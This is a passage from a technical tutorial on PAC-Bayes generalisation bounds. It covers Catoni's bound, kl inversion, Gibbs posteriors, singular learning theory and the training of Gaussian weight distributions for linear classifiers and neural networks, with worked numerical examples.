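At the best γ, the γ bound equals the quadratic bound. The quadratic bound B satisfies B = L̂(Q) + √(2BK). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, B ≤ L̂(Q) + γB/2 + K/γ, and solving for B shows that it is at most the γ bound for every γ. The two are equal when γ = √(2K/B), which is never above 1 because B is never below 2K. In the example, this γ is 0.62 and the γ bound is 0.053, while γ = 1 would give 0.061. The γ form is useful because it is linear in L̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P) once γ is fixed, which makes it easier to minimise over Q.

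### A general theorem, and Catoni's bound

Pascal Germain and others showed in 2009 that one theorem contains most of these results. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give a version with a full proof. Let Δ(a, b) be any convex function of a training loss a and a population loss b, chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

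Δ(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(I(n)/δ) ) / n,

where I(n) is the largest value, over r between 0 and 1, of

Σ C(n,k) r^k (1 − r)^(n−k) exp(nΔ(k/n, r)).

The sum runs over k from 0 to n, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The proof mostly follows that of the simplest bound, with nΔ(L̂(h), L(h)) in place of λ times the gap. Because Δ is convex, its value at the Q-averages of L̂(h) and L(h) is at most the Q-average of Δ(L̂(h), L(h)). The same steps then apply, except that a bound on the average of exp(nΔ(L̂(h), L(h))) over samples, for a fixed h, replaces Hoeffding's lemma. Maurer proved that replacing each loss with a coin toss of the same mean never lowers this average. The number of heads in n tosses is binomial, which gives the sum in I(n).

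If Δ is the binary kl, every factor containing r cancels, and the sum becomes Σ C(n,k)(k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k). Maurer's constant 2√n is an upper bound on this sum. At n = 30,000 the sum is about 218 and 2√n is about 346, so their logarithms differ by less than half a nat.

Olivier Catoni's bound of 2007 comes from another choice,

Δ(a, b) = −ln(1 − b(1 − e^(−λ/n))) − λa/n.

For this function I(n) is exactly 1, because the first term cancels the average of the exponential of the second. Solving for L(Q) gives, for a λ fixed in advance,

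L(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −( λL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) ] / (1 − e^(−λ/n)).

Catoni's bound uses the exact average for a coin toss, where the simplest bound uses Hoeffding's estimate of it. With λ = 26,500 it gives 0.0467 in the example, slightly better than kl inversion because it has no 2√n factor. But the user has to guess λ beforehand, and half that value gives 0.053, while twice that value gives 0.054.

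### Catoni's bound for every λ at once

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove a version of Catoni's bound that holds simultaneously for all λ > 0, with ln(2√n/δ), or a slightly smaller term, in place of ln(1/δ). Minimising it over λ gives the same value as kl inversion.

This follows from applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula again, this time to a coin flip. When b > a, the formula makes kl(a‖b) the maximum of Catoni's function Δ(a, b) over λ > 0, so the kl bound holds exactly when Catoni's inequality holds for every λ with K on the right-hand side. Each λ gives its own upper limit on L(Q), and kl inversion finds the smallest of these limits, which is the largest b that satisfies all the inequalities.

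The best λ is n[ln(b/a) + ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))], where b is the inverted value, and this formula gives the figure of 26,500. λ also sets the trade-off between training loss and divergence, so near this solution, lowering the training loss by 0.001 lowers the certificate as much as reducing the divergence by about 26 nats.

### Tighter closed forms

From the same result, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive a closed form without parameters. Let c = 1/(1 − e^(−λ/n)). Since 1 − e^(−x) is at most x, the all-λ bound gives L(Q) ≤ c(λ/n)L̂(Q) + cK. The inequality ln x ≤ ½(x − 1/x), for x ≥ 1, shows that c(λ/n) is at most 1 + 1/(2(c − 1)). Choosing the best c then leaves

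L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + K + √(2L̂(Q)K).

In the example this is 0.051, and it is tighter than the quadratic bound for every training loss and every K. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, October 2025) presents the same formula as new, refining a 2013 bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin that has 2K in place of K. The paper's other closed form does seem to add something. It rests on a sharper version of the refined inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ (b − a)²/(2b(1 − a)), which holds because the two sides are equal at b = a and the left side grows at least as fast from there. The result is the quadratic bound with K(1 − L̂(Q)) in place of K.

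The table compares the bounds at three training losses, with K = 0.01032 throughout.

| Bound | L̂(Q) = 0 | L̂(Q) = 0.02 | L̂(Q) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kl inversion (also Catoni's bound for all λ) | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.368 |
| L̂(Q) + K + √(2L̂(Q)K) | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.389 |
| Quadratic bound with K(1 − L̂(Q)) | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.373 |
| Quadratic bound (also γ bound at the best γ) | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.390 |
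| Classic bound | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.372 |

Kl inversion is never looser than the closed-form bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues find that the classic bound comes closest to it over the largest part of the range, the formula with K + √(2L̂(Q)K) comes closest when training loss and K are both small, and the modified quadratic bound comes closest when training loss is large. Closed forms are useful mainly as training objectives, since kl inversion takes only a fraction of a second when the goal is just to report a certificate.

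The crossover at ¼ matters in practice. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes certificates for language models that label text as safe or unsafe. On average, the classic bound and a close relative exceeded the all-λ Catoni bound by about 0.015, and the quadratic and γ bounds by about 0.069. The paper attributes the larger excess to a penalty that scales like √(KL/n), but the classic penalty scales that way too. A likelier reason is that many of these certificates were above 0.25, the only range where the quadratic bound can be looser than the classic one.

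### How the gap shrinks with more data

In the bound L̂(Q) + K + √(2L̂(Q)K), K shrinks like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, if the divergence stays the same. When the training loss is zero, the gap between the bound and the training loss is K, so it shrinks like 1/n. When the training loss stays at some positive value, the square root eventually dominates and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. The square root equals K when L̂(Q) is K/2, which is 0.005 in the example, and is twice K at a training loss of 0.02.

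A coin that lands heads with probability b has variance b(1 − b) per toss, so the average of n tosses typically differs from b by about √(b(1 − b)/n), which is of order 1/√n for a fixed b. But if a rule makes no mistakes on n examples, its error rate is probably not much above 1/n, because a rule with error rate b would make no mistakes with probability only about e^(−nb).

If the number of examples quadruples and KL(Q‖P) stays at 300, the gap under kl inversion falls from 0.027 to 0.012 at a training loss of 0.02, a factor of 2.3. At zero training loss it falls from 0.0103 to 0.0026, a factor of 4. The gap under the classic bound shrinks only by a factor of about 2 in both cases. This comparison holds KL(Q‖P) fixed, but a posterior that fits a larger sample closely will often have moved further from the prior.

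### How far the kl bound can be improved

Foong and colleagues asked how much a better choice of Δ could gain. Their answer is that, for given values of L̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), no convex function yields a limit below the largest b with

kl(L̂(Q)‖b) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

This floor is the kl bound without the 2√n. The proof shows that a convex Δ can exceed the binary kl by at most ln(I(n))/n, so the ln(I(n))/n term on the right side of the general theorem offsets any gain on the left. No Δ fixed before seeing the data can therefore give a bound whose average over samples is below the average of this floor.

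In the example the floor is 0.0467 and the kl bound is 0.0470, so the bound can hardly be improved. The gap is considerable when there are few training examples. For n = 30, a training loss of 0.02, a divergence of 1 and δ = 0.1, the floor is 0.16 and the kl bound is 0.23.

Langford asked in his 2002 thesis whether the floor is itself a valid bound, and nobody has proved that it is. Foong and colleagues optimised the convex function Δ numerically, using a small neural network to represent it, and in several simple cases the result came very close to the floor. In harder cases the optimisation was difficult, and they mention that one possible reason is that the floor may not be attainable.

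They also show that a single λ in Catoni's bound is not always a good substitute. Suppose that n = 30, δ = 0.1, the training loss is always ½, and the divergence is 1 on half of all samples and 100 on the other half. The best fixed λ gives an average limit of 0.943. The kl bound, which adapts to each sample, averages about 0.887. (Foong and colleagues print 0.836, but that is a slip, because their own floor is 0.861 here.)

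When Q equals P and the sample is in effect a test set, the general theorem can at best match the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact binomial calculation. For one mistake on 30 examples at δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound is 0.153 and the exact binomial bound is 0.124.

Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider range of losses. They identify the best convex function for each class of losses and confirm that the known bounds for bounded and sub-Gaussian losses are close to optimal.

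These results concern bounds that use only the training loss and the KL divergence, so a real improvement has to use something else. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) replaces the KL divergence with another one. For large n, the resulting gap is of order

√( ( KL(Q‖P)·TV(Q,P) + ln(√n/δ) ) / n ),

where TV is the total variation distance. Since TV is at most 1, this order is never worse than that of the classic bound. The gain is large when most of the posterior's probability stays where the prior put it. Two Gaussians of equal width with a divergence of 300 have centres more than 24 standard deviations apart, and their total variation distance is practically 1, so for them the new factor brings nothing.

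A bound can also use the spread of the losses. The kl bound depends only on their average, so it is the same for a loss of 0.02 on every example as for a loss of 1 on 2% of examples and 0 on the rest. Bounds that include an estimate of the variance, such as Tolstikhin and Seldin's (2013), can be tighter for losses that vary little. Biggs and Guedj (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds by Leveraging Example Difficulty*, reduce the variance itself by accounting for how hard each example is, and they report tighter bounds on several real datasets.

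## The distribution that minimises a bound exactly

Every bound so far rises with the training loss L̂(Q) and with the divergence KL(Q‖P), so a learner that minimises one has to trade the two off. For the simplest bound, the best trade-off has a formula. Once P, n, δ and λ are fixed, only two terms depend on Q, and the task is to minimise

L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ.

Multiplying by −λ turns this into the maximisation in the Donsker–Varadhan formula, with g(h) = −λL̂(h). The solution is therefore the prior reweighted by e^g:

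Q_λ(h) = P(h) e^(−λL̂(h)) / Z, where Z = E_P[ e^(−λL̂(h)) ].

This is the Gibbs posterior. The name comes from physics, where the probability of a state likewise falls exponentially with its energy. For any other Q, the bound exceeds its minimum by KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ, so the minimiser is unique. The minimum is λ/(8n) + (ln(1/δ) − ln Z)/λ.

For a fixed λ, Catoni's 2007 bound is an increasing function of λL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), so it has the same minimiser, as *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) proves. The kl bound equals the smallest value of Catoni's bound over all λ, so its minimiser is also a Gibbs posterior, with a λ that depends on the data.

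### An example with four hypotheses

Suppose four hypotheses have equal prior weight and make errors on 10%, 12%, 20% and 50% of 200 training examples. With λ = 50, the factors e^(−λL̂) are e^−5, e^−6, e^−10 and e^−25. Dividing them by their sum gives posterior weights of about 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 and 0. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the population loss is 0.213.

A point mass on the best hypothesis has a lower training loss than the Gibbs posterior, 0.100 against 0.106, but a higher divergence, 1.39 nats against 0.78, and its bound is 0.219. The Gibbs posterior has a lower bound because its penalty is 0.012 smaller and its training loss is only 0.006 higher.

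| λ | Posterior weights | L̂(Q_λ) | KL(Q_λ‖P) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.17, 0.01 | 0.127 | 0.32 | 0.465 |
| 50 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005, 0 | 0.106 | 0.78 | 0.213 |
| 79 | 0.83, 0.17, 0, 0 | 0.103 | 0.93 | 0.202 |
| 200 | 0.98, 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.100 | 1.30 | 0.247 |

As λ approaches zero, all the factors approach 1 and the posterior returns to the prior. As λ grows, the weight moves to the hypothesis with the lowest training loss (tied hypotheses share it in proportion to their prior weights). The bound is poor at both extremes, because ln(1/δ)/λ grows without limit as λ approaches zero and λ/(8n) dominates when λ is large.

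### Choosing λ

The best value in the table is λ = 79, but we found it by looking at the training losses, which the simplest bound does not allow. With a uniform prior on M hypotheses, we can use λ = √(8n ln(M/δ)), which can be computed without looking at the data. It is about 84 here and gives a bound of 0.203. Alquier's tutorial misprints this formula with the logarithm in the denominator, which would give λ = 19. For a point mass, a bad λ only loosens the bound, but the Gibbs posterior itself depends on λ, so using the misprinted formula would give a different predictor, with a bound of 0.310.

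In most other cases the best λ depends on the data. One remedy is to fix a finite grid of values in advance and apply the union bound, giving each value an equal share of δ. The bound then holds for every λ in the grid, so we may pick the λ that gives the smallest bound. In the example, a grid of the six powers of e between 1 and 200 gives a best bound of 0.234, at λ = 148. A grid of all the whole numbers from 1 to 200 gives 0.255. The finer grid comes closer to the ideal λ, but it leaves less of δ for each value, and in this example that matters more.

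*PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses such a grid to weight a finite set of controllers, with measured cost in place of training loss. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) does the same for a class of dependent data and obtains the same convergence rate as for independent data.

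The γ bound needs no grid, because it holds for all γ between 0 and 2 at once. Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, minimise it by alternating between two steps. For a fixed γ, the best Q is the Gibbs posterior with λ = nγ. For a fixed Q, the best γ is

γ = 2 / ( 1 + √(1 + 2L̂(Q)/K) ),

where K is again (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. Neither step can raise the bound. Starting from the prior in the four-hypothesis example, the first γ is 0.405 and the bound is 0.387. Updating Q brings it to 0.242, updating γ to 0.234, and it soon settles at 0.233 with γ = 0.563, which corresponds to λ = 113. Kl inversion then gives 0.203 for the same posterior, at no extra cost in δ, because the γ bound follows from the kl bound.

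Alternation can also be used for bounds that contain a square root. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) introduces a trade-off parameter to remove the root, alternates between optimising the parameter and the posterior, and substitutes the final posterior into the original bound.

### When alternation finds the optimum

The γ bound is convex in Q and convex in γ, but not in the two together, so alternation may stop at a minimum that is not the lowest. Putting the Gibbs posterior into the bound leaves a function of γ alone,

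( ln(2√n/δ) − ln Z ) / ( nγ(1 − γ/2) ), with λ = nγ in Z.

If this curve has a single valley, alternation reaches the bottom of it. Thiemann and colleagues prove that it does if one of two inequalities holds at each γ from √(ln(2√n/δ)/n) to 1. Writing V for the variance of the training losses of hypotheses drawn from Q_λ, the inequalities are

λ²V < 2KL(Q_λ‖P) + 2 ln(2√n/δ) and L̂(Q_λ) > (1 − γ)nV.

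In the four-hypothesis example the left side of the first never exceeds 0.5 and the right side is always above 12.

For a uniform prior, they derive a condition that guarantees a single valley and can be checked by counting. There must be few mediocre hypotheses, meaning ones neither nearly as good as the best nor clearly worse. With 2,000 hypotheses, 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, at most nine may have a training loss between 0.001 and 0.195 above the lowest. The condition is strict, and on their eight datasets even a relaxed version guaranteed a single valley only up to an average of 23 to 160 hypotheses, depending on the dataset. Yet the curve was convex for every number of hypotheses they used.

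An artificial case with n = 200, δ = 0.25 and about 2.7 million hypotheses shows that the guarantee can fail. One hypothesis has no training errors and all the others have a training loss of 0.1. The curve has two local minima. At the first, near γ = 0.5, the posterior is almost the prior, its training loss is 0.099 and the bound is 0.196. At the second, near γ = 1, nearly all the weight is on the hypothesis with no training errors and the bound is 0.195. Alternation that starts from the prior stops at the first. Its bound is only 0.001 worse, but it returns a completely different predictor. When Z is easy to compute, a simple safeguard is to evaluate the curve at many values of γ and use the one with the lowest bound, which requires no change to δ.

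The hypotheses in these experiments were kernel support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, each trained on a few examples and validated on the rest. A vote weighted by the minimising posterior was about as accurate as a single machine trained on all the data and tuned by cross-validation, and took far less computing time.

### Comparison with the best available distribution

An oracle bound, or oracle inequality, compares the learned predictor with the best one available. To derive one for the Gibbs posterior, Alquier starts from a version of the simplest bound that holds on average over samples, without the ln(1/δ) term. On each sample the Gibbs posterior makes the right-hand side as small as possible, so putting any distribution Q chosen without the data in its place can only raise it. For such a Q, the average of L̂(Q) over samples is L(Q). Hence

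E_S[L(Q_λ)] ≤ min over Q of { L(Q) + λ/(8n) + KL(Q‖P)/λ }.

A version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ has both penalties doubled and an extra 2 ln(2/δ)/λ.

With a uniform prior on M hypotheses and λ = √(8n ln M), the right-hand side is at most the lowest population loss plus √(ln M/(2n)). For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, the added term is 0.048, so we know before collecting any data that the Gibbs posterior will on average be at most 0.048 worse than the best classifier. Using four times as many examples would halve the added term.

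Under a further condition the gap shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest population loss. The Bernstein assumption is that, for some constant B and every h, the average squared difference between the losses of h and h* on an example is at most B(L(h) − L(h*)). It holds with B = 1 if h* never errs, and with a larger B if every input has a label that is clearly more likely than the alternative. Taking λ = n/max(2B, 1), Alquier proves that

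E_S[L(Q_λ)] − L(h*) ≤ 2 min over Q of { L(Q) − L(h*) + max(2B, 1)·KL(Q‖P)/n }.

If one of the 100 classifiers is perfect, the right-hand side is at most 4 ln(100)/1,000, or 0.018. Setting λ to 500 achieves this, whereas the earlier choice was 192. Whether such a large λ is justified depends on the source of the data, which we do not know.

For a continuous set of hypotheses, a point mass on h* has infinite divergence, so we need a different Q. A convenient choice is the prior restricted to the hypotheses whose loss is within r of the lowest. The loss of this Q is also within r of the lowest, and its divergence is ln(1/p(r)), where p(r) is the prior probability of that set. The guarantee is therefore good if the prior puts a reasonable amount of probability near the best hypotheses, even if most of its probability is elsewhere.

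### When the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian one

Suppose that each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible label, and let its loss on an example be minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. Then e^(−nL̂(h)) is the likelihood, the probability that h gives to all n labels together. With λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant, which is Bayes' rule. The constant Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the labels averaged over the prior, and at the minimum

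nL̂(Q_λ) + KL(Q_λ‖P) = −ln Z.

*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* uses this to show that, among models with equal shares of δ, the one with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest bound. Bayesian statisticians often compare models by marginal likelihood. The paper illustrates the result with polynomials of degree 1 to 7 fitted to 15 noisy points on a sine curve. The divergence rises with the degree, while the training loss falls steeply from degree 2 to degree 3 and very little afterwards, so degree 3 has the lowest bound.

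This justifies Bayes' rule without requiring the model to be true, but only weakly. The bound concerns the logarithmic loss, not the error rate, and this loss has no upper limit, so we must restrict the model or assume that large losses are rare. More seriously, λ = n is a poor choice for the simplest bound, because the term λ/(8n) then stays at 1/8 for losses between 0 and 1, or (b − a)²/8 for losses between a and b, however much data we collect. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* uses a constant four times larger and, in a simulated regression with losses cropped to between 1 and 4, reports a vacuous bound of 5.8 with a million examples. The sharper constant would reduce this to 2.4, of which 1.1 would remain however large the sample. The paper's own bound for unbounded losses has a permanent gap of 0.14 in the same experiment. With λ = √n these gaps shrink to zero as n grows,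 but the posterior is no longer the Bayesian one.

The equivalence also depends on the bound. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the log marginal likelihood and McAllester's bound penalise complexity differently. The penalty per example is KL/n in the first and roughly √(KL/(2n)) in the second. With 30,000 examples and a divergence of 300 nats, these are 0.01 and 0.07, so the two criteria can rank models differently.

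The permanent gap can appear in the actual error rate, not just in the proof. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) studies a rule that minimises n times the binary entropy of the training error plus w times KL(Q‖P). At w = 1 this is Bayesian prediction with a noise level estimated from the data. The paper constructs a problem in which one hypothesis with a substantial share of the prior has a low error rate, and infinitely many others are worse. Some of the worse hypotheses fit the sample better by chance, and the posterior moves to them. If the good hypothesis has an error rate of 0.10, the error rate of the Bayesian rule can come arbitrarily close to 0.28 as the sample grows. The paper's lower bounds also apply to a fully Bayesian posterior that averages over the noise level.

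The fix is to give the data less weight. Alquier cites Peter Grünwald's result that a tempered posterior, with λ = αn for a small enough α below 1, can succeed where the ordinary posterior fails. In the worst case of Zhu and colleagues, no fixed w is enough. The rule becomes consistent (its error rate approaches that of the good hypothesis or better) when w grows with n but more slowly than n/ln n, and the best rate is about √n. At that rate λ, the weight on the training loss, is again about √n instead of n.

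### Sampling in large models

For a finite list of hypotheses, Z is a sum. For a neural network, it is an integral over all the weights, which nobody can compute exactly. Averaging e^(−λL̂) over networks drawn from the prior also fails, because almost all of the integral comes from a region that the draws will miss. When the divergence of the Gibbs posterior is 300 nats, that region has a prior probability of about e^−300, or one in 10^130.

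Markov chain methods change the weights in small random steps and need only ratios of probabilities, so Z cancels. But they may take a very long time to move between separate regions of low loss, and each exact step requires a pass over the whole training set. Even a perfect sampler would not directly give a certificate, since KL(Q_λ‖P) contains ln Z.

The usual workaround is to minimise the bound over a family of distributions that we can sample from and whose KL divergence from the prior has a formula, such as Gaussians. Because the bound for Q exceeds its minimum by KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ, the best member of the family is the one closest to the Gibbs posterior in KL divergence. In Bayesian statistics this method is called variational inference. The bound remains valid under this restriction, but it may be looser.

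### Singular learning theory

By the argument about p(r), how well the exact Gibbs posterior does in a model with very many parameters depends on how fast the prior probability near the best hypotheses shrinks as r goes to zero. In a regular model with d parameters, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a single best point, so p(r) shrinks like r^(d/2). The divergence at r = 1/n is then about (d/2) ln n, which is too large for a useful bound when d is much larger than n.

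Neural networks are not regular, because many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, suppose the predictor is abx, with parameters a and b, and the target is always zero. With squared error and inputs whose mean square is 1, the excess loss is a²b², which is zero whenever a or b is zero. If the prior is uniform over a and b between −1 and 1, the set with excess loss at most 0.0001 has probability 0.056, compared with 0.00008 for a regular model with excess loss a² + b². The KL divergence from the prior restricted to this set to the full prior is 2.9 nats for abx and 9.5 nats for the regular model.

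Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed with tools from algebraic geometry, measures this with a number called the real log canonical threshold, here written Λ. Roughly, p(r) shrinks like r^Λ, up to powers of ln(1/r). Λ equals d/2 for a regular model and ½ for abx, and it is never more than d/2. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, use it to bound the excess loss of the Gibbs posterior. Under a condition much like the Bernstein assumption, and for λ equal to a small enough fixed fraction of n, the excess loss is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

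2( Λ ln n + ln(2/δ) + C ) / ( (1 − c)λ ),

where c is between 0 and 1 and C does not depend on n. The number of parameters no longer appears beside ln n. For a network whose units output the larger of zero and their input, Λ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest such network that represents the true function. If a network with 1,000 weights generated the data, Λ is at most 500, even when the fitted network has a million.

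This is an oracle inequality, since Λ depends on the unknown true function. The network result also assumes that some smaller network reproduces that function exactly, up to noise in the labels. The constant C may be large. When factors of rank 10 are used to fill in a 1,000 × 20 matrix of rank 2, the model has 10,200 parameters and Wang and Yang's formula gives Λ = 1,090. With 10,000 observations, Λ ln n is about 10,000, but their estimate of C is of the order of 102,000 times a logarithm. The bound falls roughly like (ln n)/n once n is large enough, but at this sample size it does not show that the excess loss is small.

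## Training Gaussian distributions over weights

The best Gaussian posterior is the one closest in KL divergence to the Gibbs posterior, but no formula gives its centre and widths, so we have to search for them. For linear classifiers the search needs no sampling, because a formula gives the average training error of a Gaussian over weight vectors. Neural networks have no such formula, so training estimates the average error from random draws of the weights.

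### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with weight vector v labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of v·x, the sum of the input's features multiplied by their weights. Dividing x by its length does not change the sign, so we can assume every input has length 1. The prior is N(0, I), under which the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is N(w, I), the same distribution centred at w.

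If v comes from the posterior, v·x is normal with mean w·x and variance 1. For an example with label y, the drawn classifier errs when y(v·x) is negative. This happens with probability Φ̄(y(w·x)), where Φ̄(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a. Hence

L̂(Q) = (1/n) Σ Φ̄(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) and KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/2.

The direction of w determines which label w itself gives to an input, and its length determines how much the noise matters. Suppose n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, and every training example lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance (margin) of 0.2. If w has length 10, the random classifier misclassifies 2.3% of the training examples, the divergence is 50 nats and the kl bound is 0.043. At length 15, the figures are 0.13%, 112.5 nats and 0.017. At length 20, the training error is practically zero, but the divergence is 200 nats and the bound rises to 0.021.

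This calculation does not involve the number of features. Langford and Shawe-Taylor used the construction in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* to bound the error of the ordinary classifier w. Whenever w errs, at least half of the draws err too, so the loss of w is at most 2L(Q). Langford and Shawe-Taylor stated their bound as an optimisation problem. *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* solves it explicitly and finds the resulting bound significantly tighter than earlier margin bounds.

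### The support vector machine as a near relative

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, turned these formulas into learning algorithms, taking the Gaussian integrals from Langford (2005). Minimising Catoni's bound for a fixed λ means minimising λL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P). With C = λ/n, this is

C Σ Φ̄(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) + ½‖w‖².

The support vector machine (SVM), the standard linear classifier of the time, minimises

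C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) + ½‖w‖².

The penalty on w is the same, and only the loss on each example differs. If y(w·x) is −3, far on the wrong side, the SVM's loss is 4 and the PAC-Bayes loss is 0.999. An outlier or a mislabelled example therefore affects the SVM's weights much more. The SVM's objective is convex and has a single minimum, but the PAC-Bayes objective can have several, so Germain and colleagues ran gradient descent from ten random starting points when C was at most 10, and from a hundred when it was larger.

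In *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, Laviolette (2010) jokes that the theory has rediscovered the SVM, up to a convex relaxation. This is a relaxation only in a loose sense, because the SVM's loss is sometimes smaller than the random classifier's error rate. At y(w·x) = 1, the SVM's loss is zero, but the random classifier errs 16% of the time.

Germain and colleagues also minimised the kl bound directly. The inverted kl has no formula, but its gradient does. It is a positive multiple of

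λ∇L̂(Q) + ∇KL(Q‖P).

Here λ is the value that makes Catoni's bound tightest at the current training loss and divergence, so each step of gradient descent is a step on Catoni's objective with an updated λ. The kl objective usually seemed to have only one minimum, so it was minimised only once.

Laviolette's slides give results on 19 small datasets. One method minimised the kl bound, and another minimised Catoni's objective, with C chosen by ten-fold cross-validation. The table shows four of the datasets. Each cell has the test error of the classifier w, followed by the kl bound for the randomised classifier around it.

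| Dataset | Training examples | SVM | Minimiser of the kl bound | Catoni's objective, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-A | 353 | 0.183 / 0.591 | 0.150 / 0.341 | 0.160 / 0.375 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 479 | 0.081 / 0.555 | 0.365 / 0.426 | 0.077 / 0.548 |
| Handwritten 0 or 8 | 500 | 0.003 / 0.257 | 0.009 / 0.202 | 0.004 / 0.320 |
| Adult | 1,809 | 0.159 / 0.535 | 0.173 / 0.274 | 0.164 / 0.372 |

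The minimiser of the kl bound had a smaller bound than the SVM on all 19 datasets, but a higher test error on 14 of them. On tic-tac-toe it made more than four times as many errors as the SVM. The cross-validated method had a lower test error than the SVM on ten datasets, a higher one on five and the same on four, but its bounds were looser than the minimiser's wherever the slides give both. With a few hundred examples, each nat of divergence raises the bound so much that minimising the bound keeps w short and the fit poor. Cross-validation instead chooses C by measured error, and the bound still holds with the same δ because C affects only the posterior.

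### Gradients through random weights

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and there is no formula for its average training error under a Gaussian. The KL divergence still has a formula, even if every weight has its own centre μ and standard deviation s.

Reparametrisation means writing each random weight as W = μ + sV, where V is a standard normal variable. The distribution of V doesn't depend on μ or s, so the derivative of an average over V is the average of the derivatives. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for training networks, computes the derivative g of the loss with respect to each weight. The derivative with respect to μ is then g, and the derivative with respect to s is gV. A single draw of all the weights gives noisy but unbiased estimates of both averages. The method at most roughly doubles the computation in a training step.

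The average of gV turns out to be s times H, where H is the average curvature of the training loss in the direction of that weight. This shows where the widths settle. For the objective λL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) and a prior of width σ, the derivative with respect to s is λsH + s/σ² − 1/s. Setting it to zero gives

1/s² = 1/σ² + λH.

With σ = 0.1, λ = 30,000 and H = 0.01, the width settles at 0.05. If the loss does not depend on a weight at all, H is zero and the weight keeps the prior's width. Such weights add nothing to the divergence if their centres also stay at the prior's centre, however many there are.

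### A smooth loss in place of the error count

This calculation needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, so it does not work with the error count. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no predicted label, so the derivative g is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it to reduce the errors.

The usual replacement, or surrogate, is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It has no upper limit, but the bounds need a loss between 0 and 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore raise any probability below 0.00001 to that value and divide the cross-entropy by ln(100,000), about 11.5.

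The new loss is between 0 and 1 but is scaled differently from the error rate. A network that gives equal probability to each of ten labels has a clipped cross-entropy of 0.2 and an average error rate of 0.9. In the experiments below, the error rate of a trained randomised network is roughly three and a half times its clipped cross-entropy. Using this surrogate in the objective therefore gives training errors less weight, relative to the divergence, than using the error rate in the same bound would. The resulting guarantee also applies to the cross-entropy, so bounding the error rate requires a separate calculation after training.

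### From four hidden units to half a million weights

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained networks with noisy weights in 1993. According to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017), they minimised the squared training error plus the KL divergence from a prior. Their networks had hundreds of inputs and four hidden units, and were trained on a few hundred examples. Hinton and van Camp did not compute a numerical bound.

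John Langford and Rich Caruana computed a PAC-Bayes bound in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. They first trained an ordinary network. Then, for each weight, they found the largest change that raised the training error by no more than a set amount, such as one percentage point, and made the width of the noise on that weight proportional to that change. This does not work for large networks, where changing a single weight often has a negligible effect on the error. Measuring the weights separately then gives no information about how much noise can be added to all of them at once.

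Dziugaite and Roy learned all the widths at once by gradient descent on the bound. They used the 55,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, sorted into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They first trained an ordinary network for 20 passes through the data. Starting from that network, they minimised the classic bound over the centres and widths of the posterior for 200,000 steps, with a logistic loss in place of the error count.

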